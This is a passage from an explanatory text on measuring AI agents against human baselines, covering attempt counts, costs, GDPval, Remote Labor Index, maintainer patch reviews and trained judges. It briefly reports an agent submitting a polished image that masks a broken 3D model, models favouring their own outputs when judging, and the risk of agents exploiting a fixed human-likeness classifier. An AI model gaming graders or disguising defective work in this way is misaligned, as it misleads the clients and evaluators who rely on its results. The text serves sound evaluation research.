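| 3 | 68.5 |
| 4 | 70.3 |
| 5 | 71.6 |
| 10 | 75.4 |

The people are equally good in every row. A system that scores 70 would pass if the evaluator hired three of them and fail if she hired four, so "better than the best human" means little without the number of attempts. Percentiles don't have this problem, since a larger sample makes them more precise without systematically raising them. Burnell and colleagues mention the sample maximum as a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile, but note its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

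With so few people, chance strongly affects the baseline. Two randomly chosen performers will both score below the system's 63 in 38% of cases, and the system will then beat the baseline even though the better of two scores is, on average, above 63. If the evaluator averages the better of two scores over eight such tasks, the baseline will still fall below 63 about 18% of the time.

Scoring errors also raise a best-attempt bar, because the top score often belongs to someone the raters happened to overrate. Suppose true differences between people have a standard deviation of 6 and rating errors have one of 8, which together give the 10 used above. The better of two scores still averages 65.6, but the true quality of that work averages only about 62. A system whose true quality is 63 would lose to work that is, on average, slightly worse than its own. To avoid this, the evaluator can have new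 raters score the winning human attempt and set the bar using only their scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human attempts at eight tasks, an average of three per task. They set a demanding baseline by comparing the best human attempt at each task with the average of six runs by each model. Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the experts need 20 hours of processor time to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. For each score, the researchers used the expert who reached it with the least compute, so the combined baseline can be harder to beat than any one person's attempt.

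Claude Opus 5.5 still beat the best expert, with a multiplier of 2.30 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-6 Astra's multiplier was 1.60, but its interval ran from 0.77 to 3.02, so it may or may not be better than the best expert. The intervals come from resampling the tasks and the models' runs while keeping the experts' attempts fixed, so they only indirectly reflect chance in which experts were hired, through differences between tasks.

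The size of the lead also depends on what the evaluator measures. Opus 5.5's final score averaged 1.14 on a scale where 0 is a weak starting solution and 1 is the best expert's score. It reached the experts' level much sooner than they did but finished only moderately above it.

The average performance of qualified consultants is the most useful bar for the bicycle maker, because it shows whether the agent does better than the consultant he would probably get. GDPval uses a bar of this kind, with a single professional deliverable for each task. A best-attempt bar makes sense if the client would commission several reports and use the best. The agent should then also get several attempts, and someone who doesn't know the final scores should choose among them, since the client would also have to choose without scores.

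### Recruiting and paying performers

Good performers are expensive. An expert attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks cost $9,123 on average, or about $219,000 for all 24 attempts. This included a salary of $119 an hour, processor time and the AI coding agent that ran the experiments. The experts worked a median of 67 hours each. People who can spare that much time may not be typical of their field, so an evaluator should record who declined the job as well as who accepted it.

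The researchers also paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before starting. During this time, the experts were given only a general description of the problem. This is sensible because an AI system starts with broad knowledge of the published research, while a specialist may have spent the past year on something else. Similarly, a consultant who last worked on bicycles in 2023 could be given a paid day to catch up on the German market.

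None of these baselines compared ways of paying people. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, as it does for raters, but gives performers no particular reason to do well. The evaluator can add a bonus for work that blinded raters judge good enough to send to a client. The people who wrote the task should not perform it, because they know how it will be scored.

With a fixed number of attempts, the evaluator can put several people on each task or spread them over more tasks. To estimate the average gap between agent and human, spreading them is better. Let T be the number of tasks and k the number of people on each. Ignoring variation between the agent's own runs, the variance of the estimate is

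σ_task² / T + σ_person² / (Tk),

where σ_task measures how much the true gap varies between tasks and σ_person how much people vary on the same task. If both are 10 points, 30 attempts at 30 tasks give a standard error of 2.6 points, while three attempts at each of ten tasks give 3.7. But with one attempt per task, the evaluator can't separate differences between people from differences between tasks. She can put a second person on perhaps a third of the tasks to find out how much people vary. A best-attempt bar needs several people on every task.

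### Whether performers may use AI

An evaluator who bans AI measures people working in a way that many professionals no longer do, while one who allows it measures a person and a model working together. Either baseline can be useful, but the evaluator has to report which one she measured and check that performers followed the rule. Without that check, the baseline can include unintended machine work, as some of Microsoft's crowd translations did.

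TasteVal banned AI only for the skill being tested. People and models both described their experiments to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote and ran the code without being told who had sent the request. The human experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. For the bicycle report, the equivalent would be to let the consultant and the agent use the same translation tool for German sources, but forbid the consultant to ask a chatbot whether the company should enter the market.

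*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026) allowed its human participants much more help. In each of its seven tasks, an AI system interviews a simulated business user and then builds a working agent, such as one that checks invoices against contracts. Two people attempted each task, and neither had written it. They had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, a programming assistant, running Claude Opus 4.8. The AI system in the comparison was also Opus 4.8, working alone in the benchmark's own software. The AI system's scores below are averages over three successful builds.

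| Task for the finished agent | Weaker human attempt | Human average | Better human attempt | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarise customer calls | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Find policy violations | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Make slides | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Serve airline customers | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answer questions about sales data | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
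| Serve bank customers | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The AI system beat the weaker human attempt on four tasks, the human average on three and the better attempt on one. Depending on which baseline is chosen, someone could use the same results to claim or deny that AI has caught up with people.

Two attempts are too few to settle most of these comparisons. On customer calls, the system scored about 0.04 above the human average, but the two people's scores were 0.29 apart, so a different pair could easily have reversed the result. The evidence is clearer on invoices and policy violations, where both people did better than the system's average, though the system's invoice scores varied widely between builds.

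Because the people also had Opus 4.8, the comparison comes closer to showing what a person adds to the model, and can't show how the model compares with an unaided person. People with the model averaged 0.58 over the seven tasks, and the model alone averaged 0.54. This small difference may not be due to the people, because they used the model in Claude Code, and in the main benchmark Opus 4.8 did better in Claude Code than in the software it used here when working alone.

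The people contributed by asking better questions. They obtained 83% of the requirements that the simulated user was holding back, against 59% for Opus 4.8 across the benchmark. They also kept returning to the user as they worked, usually more than 20 times per attempt, while the AI system tended to ask its questions first and then build. To separate the people's contribution from the assistant's, an evaluator needs three groups: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model, all using the same software where possible.

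### Equal conditions and their limits

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to get the same instructions, examples, response format and access to tools. This is a good starting point, because any difference in these conditions could explain the result. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models on four tasks, and Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the fall was not statistically significant. The experts had never attempted this harder version, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound on how the model would compare with experts who faced the same difficulty.

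Identical rules can still favour one side. Ying and colleagues cite Firestone, who distinguished what a person or machine can do from what it does under particular test conditions. Hu and Frank showed that extra task demands can hide a model's abilities, and such demands can hide people's abilities too. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had to describe every experiment in writing for the coding agent, and an automated monitor rejected descriptions that broke the rules or left out too much. It rejected 5.6 descriptions per human attempt but only 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5. For the experts, rejections per proposed experiment fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of processor time, so they were probably still learning the format.

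Jaffe and Sherburn don't see the rejected descriptions as clear evidence that the setup limited the experts' performance. The descriptions used no processor time, but they did take up the experts' attention. A paid practice task would let people learn the format before their scores count.

Time limits are harder to make fair. In AppSci-Bench, Opus 4.8 took a median of 13 minutes per build, while people had about four hours. Most people would hardly have finished interviewing the user in 13 minutes, and a model given four hours may leave most of that time unused. An equal time limit therefore favours the faster side, unless the slower side has enough time to finish properly.

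An alternative is to limit whichever resource is scarce. TasteVal gave human experts and AI agents 40 hours on one processor and 120 hours overall. Time spent thinking did not count towards the 40 hours, and no human attempt reached the overall limit, so experts could think slowly without losing processor time. This works for machine-learning experiments, where computing is often the bottleneck. For a market report, the scarce resource is more likely to be money or the time the client is willing to wait.

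The comparison changes greatly when agents and experts have equal budgets. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, so the price of one expert attempt would pay for about 32 of them. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that agents could do much better with the experts' budget. No single budget is right for every user, so showing how both sides' scores rise with time and cost is more informative. An agent may outscore experts when both have one hour but fall behind when both have forty, or it may lead at both time limits and cost far less.

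The evaluator also needs to decide what feedback to allow. A consultant normally sends the client a draft and revises it after learning, for example, that the growth forecast is unconvincing. If the evaluation allows only one submission, it measures consultants without part of their normal working method. If only the consultant gets comments, the comparison is unfair to the agent. The evaluator can give both sides one round of comments from the same client and score both the first and the revised versions. She should also let each side ask questions during the work. In TasteVal, people asked about the coding agent's progress a median of 28 times per attempt, while 31% of the models' runs included no questions.

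Some differences between the human's and the agent's working conditions are worth keeping. If the aim is to predict what a client would get, each side can use its normal tools, as long as both have the same brief and sources and the evaluator reports the differences. A consultant shouldn't have to write through an agent's command line, for example, or an agent work from screenshots because the consultant uses a mouse. A test of reasoning ability needs more closely matched conditions. Even then, equal access to tools may not make the comparison fair, because an AI system may have a search tool built in, while psychologists usually restrict such tools when they test people.

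### Recording the baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, has a short checklist for human baselines that works equally well for market reports. It covers the number of people, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, their performance statistics, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. The evaluator also has to justify using a human figure that is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's, such as the best human attempt compared with an average model run.

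Developers don't yet report evaluations consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three frontier model reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of them.

The evaluator of the bicycle report can write most of this down before she hires anyone. Her plan should also specify which attempts she will exclude, such as those that ignore the brief or break the rule on AI. If she can't afford any performers, under STREAM she should explain the lack of a human comparison and give another reference point, such as experts' estimates of how well a person would do.

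## Comparing an agent's finished work with a professional's

An evaluator who has an agent's report and a consultant's report on the same brief can ask raters which one is better, or whether a client would accept the agent's. The choice of task and question can greatly change the result. In two studies with human raters, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won about 76% of its comparisons with law professors but produced acceptable work on only 0.8% of freelance projects.

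### How GDPval compares deliverables

GDPval's expert comparison covers 220 public tasks, five from each of its 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt every task three times and cleaned the file names. Three experts from the task's occupation then compared each unlabelled attempt with the professional's deliverable. They could declare a tie, and they wrote down their reasons.

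Each task gets nine comparisons, for a total of 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of professional time.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat the professionals in just over half the tasks. The two figures are inconsistent unless they counted tasks instead of single comparisons for the second.

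Because a tie counts as a full win here, a model that was as good as the professionals would score above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win or tie 55% of comparisons, so a model at 47.6% would be about seven points short of parity. The nine comparisons on each task are not independent, so the 95% margin of error lies somewhere between about 2 points, if they were unrelated, and nearly 7 points, if they always agreed. A win rate for a single occupation is much less certain because it depends on only five tasks.

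Opus 4.1 stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, and GPT-5 for its accuracy, but GPT-5's win rate was only 39.0%. A client who mainly needs an accurate market-size figure might reasonably prefer GPT-5, even though it came second. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a prompt that told it to check its work, and most of the instructions were about layout. Its win rate rose by five points, closing more than half of the gap with Opus 4.1. Some of that gain was deserved, since more than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares.

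The blinding was imperfect because the models had recognisable styles. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The team left these clues in because removing them would have altered the work. Nobody knows which way this moved the scores. Raters who recognised AI work might have marked it down because they dislike AI, or scored it too generously because they expected little of it.

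People graded all the results above, but other GDPval scores come from models. The team has its own automated grader, and the company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, in which a language model compares AI systems' deliverables with one another. GDPval-AA's ratings therefore don't show how often a system beats a professional. Whether a newer GDPval score is comparable with the 47.6% depends on whether people or a model graded it and what the AI system's work was compared with.

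### What a win rate is worth

A client doesn't need the agent to win, only to save time or money without causing harm. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the saving for a professional who asks a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole job herself if it isn't good enough. Let M be the model's time, R her review time, H the time she would need alone, and w the model's win rate. The expected time is

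M + R + (1 − w)H.

GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes per job (M), reviewing its work takes 109 minutes (R), and the professional takes 404 minutes to do the job herself (H). With a win rate of 0.39 (w), the average time per job is 360 minutes. The model works 90 times faster than the professional, but using it makes her only 1.12 times faster, because reviewing takes nearly two hours and she still does most jobs herself. With these times, a model saves her time only if its win rate exceeds about 28%, so GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have slowed her down.

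The formula assumes that every winning deliverable is usable and every losing one is not. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing deliverables, they judged that about half were acceptable but weaker than the human's, and that 23% were better than the human's even though they had lost. They judged the remaining 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that they called catastrophic.

If every winning deliverable was usable, these ratings imply that about 82% of GPT-5's work was good enough to use. A professional who accepted all of that work would need about 185 minutes per task and be more than twice as fast. But about 2% of all the deliverables would be catastrophic, and the formula doesn't account for the extra harm these could do. A bicycle maker who enters the German market because of one bad report could lose more than he saved on all the others.

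### Asking whether a client would accept the work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses acceptance of the work as its main measure. Its 240 projects, most of them past jobs that freelancers sold to the researchers, cover fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5.

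Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. They judge whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

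When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects (6 of 240). Many failures were obvious. About 18% of AI deliverables had corrupted files, 36% were incomplete and 46% were of poor quality, and some had more than one of these faults.

The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each verdict, much less than GDPval's experts. That is long enough to notice that a video runs eight seconds when the client ordered eight minutes, but perhaps not to find a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet. As agents stop making obvious mistakes, the same evaluation may become too lenient unless evaluators get more time.

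Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed on 94.4% of these verdicts. When nearly everything fails, however, evaluators often agree by chance. If each evaluator accepted 4% of deliverables, which fits the scores at launch, two who chose at random would agree 92.3% of the time, and kappa would be only 0.27. The low automation rate is still believable, because the evaluators agreed that most of the work failed, but the 94.4% figure doesn't show whether they agreed about the few deliverables that passed.

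Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also used human evaluators, reports that Claude Fable 5 produced passing work on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. These rates correspond to 38, 20 and 15 projects, so Fable 5's lead is fairly clear, but the gap between the other two could easily be chance. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a negligible difference.

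The rise is due to the agents' setup as well as to better models. The newer agents could operate more than 30 professional applications, had up to 24 hours per project, and revised their work after comments from a second AI agent that critiqued it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50, because its developer charges more for each token. The results measure the combined performance of the model, tools and critic, so they don't show how much of it is due to the model.

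The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the evaluators with an automated judge. The judge ranked the models nearly correctly but gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, two to three times the scores the evaluators gave them. One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why. A client had asked for a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and automated judges still operate 3D software poorly.

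### Asking the people who would have to use it

In software projects, maintainers decide which changes to accept. In a study from March 2026, four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents and 47 written by people. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to check whether a patch solves a real problem from a software project.

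The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They either approved it for merging into the project or requested changes. The researchers assumed that maintainers would have rejected any agent patch that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers would have merged such a patch for only 1 of 27 problems.

The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. Reviewers disagree about style and standards, so even a perfect agent might not reach 100%. The researchers therefore divided each agent's approval rate by 68%. An agent with a 34% approval rate, half the human rate, gets a score of 50%. Every human patch passed the automatic tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

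The maintainers' approval rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below the test scores before this normalisation and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the average agent passed the tests on about 58% of problems and won approval on about 23%, or 33% after normalisation. The maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code, and others because they broke something else or did not solve the problem.

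#### How far to trust the normalised score

The published error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline, which comes from only 47 patches. A rough 95% interval for the baseline is 55% to 81%. An agent with 34% approval could therefore have a normalised score anywhere from 42% (34/81) to 62% (34/55), before allowing for uncertainty in the 34%. The main finding holds across this range, since the average gap would still be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%.

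Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never approve a bad patch. Let q be the share of an agent's patches that deserve approval, a the chance that a maintainer approves a good patch, and b the chance that she approves a bad one. The approval rate is then

qa + (1 − q)b.

If maintainers sometimes approve bad patches, dividing the overall approval rate by the approval rate for good patches overestimates the share of good patches. For example, if maintainers approve 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, an overall approval rate of 34% means that (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or about 41%, of the patches were good. Dividing 0.34 by 0.68 would give 50%. An evaluator can estimate the approval rate for bad patches by secretly including some with known faults.

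The researchers note that maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks and may have recognised human patches that their projects had already merged. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. For this reason, the researchers do not claim that the agents were unable to write acceptable patches, and they expect that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

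The models are also old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's test score would not reliably estimate its approval rate. The study offers only weak evidence that the gap is growing. Approval rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank when the researchers included only the best model of each period.

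### Short answers from law professors

A comparison from legal education was much more favourable to AI. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited sixteen professors who taught contract law from the same textbook. The professors wrote answers to 40 questions that a student might ask after class, then judged pairs of unlabelled answers that never included their own. For each pair, they had to choose the answer they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. They made 2,918 choices, including some between two AI answers.

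Gemini 2.5 Pro won 75.9% of its comparisons with the professors, and NotebookLM, a Google product that could consult the textbook, won 74.7%. The professors also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the human ones as harmful to a student's learning. Since most answers from both sides were not flagged, the professors probably lost many comparisons because the AI's answer was somewhat better, not because their own was harmful.

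The human baseline was deliberately modest, since professors were supposed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and do no research. Their answers fairly represent what a student gets after class, but not the best a professor could write. Individual professors' win rates against the AI systems ranged from 3% to 51%, so the AI answers beat those of a typical professor in this group and roughly equalled those of the best one.

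The evidence that professors rewarded content over style is incomplete. Salinas and colleagues told the models to match the typical length of human answers and measured seven features of the text, including length and confident tone. These features explained only part of the AI advantage. Better legal content could explain the rest, but so could features of style that the researchers didn't measure. Only sixteen of the sixty professors invited took part, and those at highly ranked schools were overrepresented.

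Salinas and colleagues later used a language model as the judge to extend the ranking to newer models, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. The human results cover only the two Google systems from August 2025.

### Research papers judged by the original authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that takes people months. They took the central question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper answering each question, with $3,000 for the model and a separate budget for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

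The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak tests. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

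Several AI reviewing tools commented on the agents' drafts, often raising the same faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of redesigning the experiments, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues chose these reviewers because they could judge the work in depth, which ordinary reviewers often can't. They cite tests in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers and found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that a paper is bad, but these scores were at the bottom of the scale and the reviewers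 gave specific reasons.

The study also lacks a human baseline, since no human research team was given the same question and six days to work on it. The result therefore shows that the agents missed the conference's standard, but not whether people would have met it under those conditions. Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw most of the same failures, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation.

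### Why the verdicts differ

| Work | Typical human effort | What raters decided | Agent's chance to revise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to law students | 3 minutes or less | Which answer to give a student | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro won 75.9% |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | About 7 hours | Which deliverable was better | None from raters | Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% |
| Software patches | About 17 changed lines | Whether to merge the patch | None | Average of five models: 33% after normalisation |
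| Freelance projects | Median of 11.5 hours | Whether a client would accept the work | Comments from an AI critic in the newest runs | Fable 5 passed on 15.8% |
| Research papers | Months | Whether to accept the paper | Comments from AI reviewers | Opus 4.8 failed on both |

The table suggests that agents do worse as the work gets longer, but the evidence within the studies is mixed. On GDPval, agents' win rates were highest for tasks that took people under two hours and fell steadily after that. On the freelance projects, success did not fall with length. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding jobs in minutes. An evaluator therefore can't predict an agent's result just from the hours a professional would need, because the kind of work matters too.

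GPT-5 won 39.0% of its comparisons on GDPval but passed on only 1.7% of freelance projects, though both evaluations compared its work with a professional's. A stricter question doesn't explain the whole gap either, because about 82% of its GDPval work may have been usable, judging by the experts' ratings. Much of the gap probably arises because many of the freelance projects needed 3D models, video or other files that GPT-5 could not properly inspect. The bicycle report is closer to a GDPval task, so a low score on freelance animation is weak evidence that an agent would write the report badly.

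A preference between two reports doesn't show whether either is fit to send, so an evaluator should also ask whether a client would accept each one. The preference question should come first, because a rater who has just rejected a report may find it hard to admit that it was the better one.

GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut their requests to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. The freelance projects also came with complete briefs, because the researchers removed any project that needed conversation with the client. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that even high scores on both benchmarks would not imply that AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

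A bicycle maker might ask in a single sentence whether to sell in Germany. A consultant would ask what kinds of bicycle he makes, and so avoid estimating the size of the wrong market. An evaluator who writes all such answers into the brief removes one of the consultant's advantages, which is knowing what to ask. Without them, both the consultant and the agent need someone who can answer their questions.

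Revision can help either the agent or the professional, but only if the comments lead to real improvements. The Center for AI Safety found that its critic improved the freelance work, while the research agents received sound criticism and made the wrong changes. If the evaluator allows a round of comments on the bicycle report, she should record how long the client spends on them, because an agent that needs two hours of correction may save no time.

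She should also mix some reports by other consultants with the agent's, without labels, and ask the same raters whether a client would accept each one. The freelance index has no such check, so nobody knows how often its evaluators would accept a second freelancer's work. If they accepted it only 68% of the time, as the maintainers did with human patches, Fable 5's 15.8% would be about 23% of the human rate. A precise baseline takes many reports. With 47 human patches, the interval around 68% was 26 points wide, and halving that width would take nearly 190.

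## Training and testing a judge on human ratings

A developer can train a judge to predict how human raters will rate an output, or to recognise work done by human performers. For the bicycle report, the developer could train one judge on consultants' verdicts on many reports, and another on the reports themselves, labelled "written by a consultant" or "written by an agent". The two judges would mostly agree while agents write plainly worse reports than consultants, because raters would also prefer the consultants' reports. If an agent writes a better report than a consultant, the judge that predicts ratings can still give it a high score, but the judge that recognises human work may give it a low one because it doesn't look like a consultant's.

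### The Navigation Turing Test

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained automated judges to recognise human movement in a video game, then checked whether the judges also predicted human ratings. Seven people and two kinds of AI agent steered a character across a large map to one of 16 places. The "symbolic" agent received only numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene, so its information was closer to what a player sees.

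Sixty people each watched ten pairs of videos and chose the video in each pair that they thought was more likely to show a human player. Half compared human players with the hybrid agent in six pairs, and the other half compared human players with the symbolic agent in six pairs. In the remaining four pairs, everyone compared the two agents with each other. Individual assessors correctly identified the human 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% of the time against the symbolic agent. The majority of assessors chose correctly on every pair that included a human.

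The researchers then trained six classifiers. Two used the character's coordinates and two used video frames, with one of each pair working moment by moment and the other on a sequence. The fifth used a drawing of the route on the map, and the sixth used a "barcode" that compressed each video frame into a single line. The researchers trained all six on the true identity of the player, without using any human ratings. The test videos came from three players and several saved versions of the agents, none of which had contributed to the training data.

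On these videos, accuracy ranged from 58.3% for the route drawings to 85.0% for both classifiers that used coordinates. Since the majority of assessors had always identified the human, each classifier's accuracy was also its rate of agreement with the majority. On pairs of agents, however, all six classifiers had low accuracy, and some of their rankings were opposite to the assessors'.

The training labels explain much of this failure. When neither video shows a person, "which one is human?" has no right answer, and a classifier can separate people from agents without ranking the agents. The evidence is thin because the assessors saw at most eight such pairs. The assessors' preferences also varied with the context. The hybrid agent got 78% of the votes from the group that had seen it beside people and 62% from the group that had seen the symbolic agent beside people. A judge trained on one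 group's ratings could therefore look worse when tested on the other's.

Classifiers using coordinates beat those using video, probably because the video classifiers overfitted to a small training set. Devlin and colleagues had expected the best results from inputs close to what the assessors saw. A judge can evidently match people's verdicts using evidence those people never saw. This becomes a problem if an agent changes one kind of evidence without the other, for example by learning to produce human-looking coordinates while its character faces a wall. The researchers advise against using their classifiers as a reward in training, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

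Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, used a statistical test instead of a classifier. They cut each recording into short stretches of movement, shifted every stretch to the same starting point, and tested how far an agent's movements differed from human players'. The resulting p-value can rank agents by similarity to people, and it agreed with anonymous human judgements. But it depends on a sensitivity setting that the researcher chooses, and it can reflect differences that no viewer would notice or care about.

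### Learning to predict ratings

Most learned judges for text predict ratings. *PEAR* (2026) describes one that takes a source text and two translations and predicts how much higher people would rate one than the other. Its developers turned existing ratings into differences. If raters gave translation A 80 points and B 65, the judge should answer +15 for A against B, and −15 when the two change places. With f for the judge's answer and h for the human rating, training shrinks the gap between f(A, B) and h(A) − h(B). It also adds a penalty proportional to

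[f(A, B) + f(B, A)]²,

which is zero only if swapping the translations exactly reverses the answer. This works against position bias during training. The developers started with a large stock of simple ratings and finished with professional error marking. They selected the final version on ratings from 2023 and tested it on those from 2024, where it beat judges with the same training data and base models that scored one translation at a time.

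GDPval's grader does a harder version of this job, since it compares whole professional deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues based it on GPT-5 and measured its agreement with experts as

E[1 − |H − A|],

where E denotes the average, and H and A are the expert's and the grader's verdicts (1 for the model's deliverable, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for the human's). The grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time.

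The five-point gap looks small partly because agreement starts from a high base. If the experts' verdicts average 0.40, a grader that always picks the human's work, without opening a file, scores 1 − 0.40, or 60%. The trained grader gets only about halfway from 60% to the experts' figure. For GPT-4o, whose win rate was 12.5%, always picking the human's work would score roughly 88%, which helps explain why both agreement figures were highest for the less capable models.

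Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If there are no ties and both raters favour the model's work 40% of the time, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 52%, which gives a kappa of 0.39 between two experts and 0.29 between the grader and an expert. A grader that always picks the human's work has a kappa of zero.

The 65.7% also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was likely to grade badly. It had no internet access, could run only Python, displayed some documents in the wrong fonts and handled sounds other than speech poorly. The exclusions barely affect the average, which would be 64.8% even if agreement on the 12 tasks were only 50%. But there is no evidence that the grader works for tasks that depend on music or live websites. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

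Agreement was weaker on the work of capable OpenAI models, which the researchers link to earlier findings that models favour their own responses. An agreement figure can't confirm this because it doesn't show whether the judge scored too high or too low. To find out, the evaluator subtracts the experts' average verdict from the judge's average verdict for each system. If the result is +0.05 for one agent and −0.05 for another, the comparison between them is off by 0.10, even if the judge agrees with experts equally often on both.

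*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) compares a judge's scores with human ratings of images from eight experimental conditions to check whether the judge's bias differs between conditions. The judge's scores were 0.067 below the human average, and this bias did not differ detectably between conditions. A bias that all the conditions share cancels out in comparisons between them. With only 21 images per condition, the check could still have missed a moderate difference in bias.

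### Whether agreement between raters is a ceiling

Evaluators often treat agreement between human raters as the highest agreement a judge could reach. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) used the average agreement between single raters and the pooled ratings as an upper bound, but noted that models might exceed it because it was only an estimate. A judge can also exceed the agreement between raters by being more consistent than they are, as GPT-5.5 may have done with the research reports.

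The same reasoning applies to GDPval. If every pair of deliverables has a better one, there are no ties, and each expert independently picks the better one with probability p, two experts agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two equally accurate experts choose between two labels, make mistakes independently and agree 71% of the time, each is right about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with a single expert about 82% of the time, 11 points above the supposed ceiling of 71%, and would disagree only when the expert was wrong.

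The same assumptions give an estimate of the grader's accuracy. If a judge is right with probability q and an expert with probability p, the two agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). GDPval's figures then imply that the grader is right 74% of the time and an expert 82%, so the five-point gap in agreement corresponds to an eight-point gap in accuracy.

*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark of travel plans, uses a version of this calculation with three possible verdicts. Annotators agreed with one another 71.7% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. A model that matched single annotators 60.3% of the time would be right about 69% of the time. As a check, the researchers used the formula to predict how often three annotators would all agree. The prediction, about 59%, matched the observed rate, though some mixtures of easy and disputed items would produce the same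 number.

How often a judge can agree with a single expert depends on how the pairs differ in difficulty. Experts would also agree 71% of the time if they all got 42% of the pairs right and chose at random on the other 58%. In that case no judge could agree with a single expert more than 71% of the time, because no judge could do better than chance at predicting the random choices.

| | Every pair equally hard | 42% clear pairs, 58% toss-ups |
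|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71% | 71% |
| Three experts all agree | 56.5% | 56.5% |
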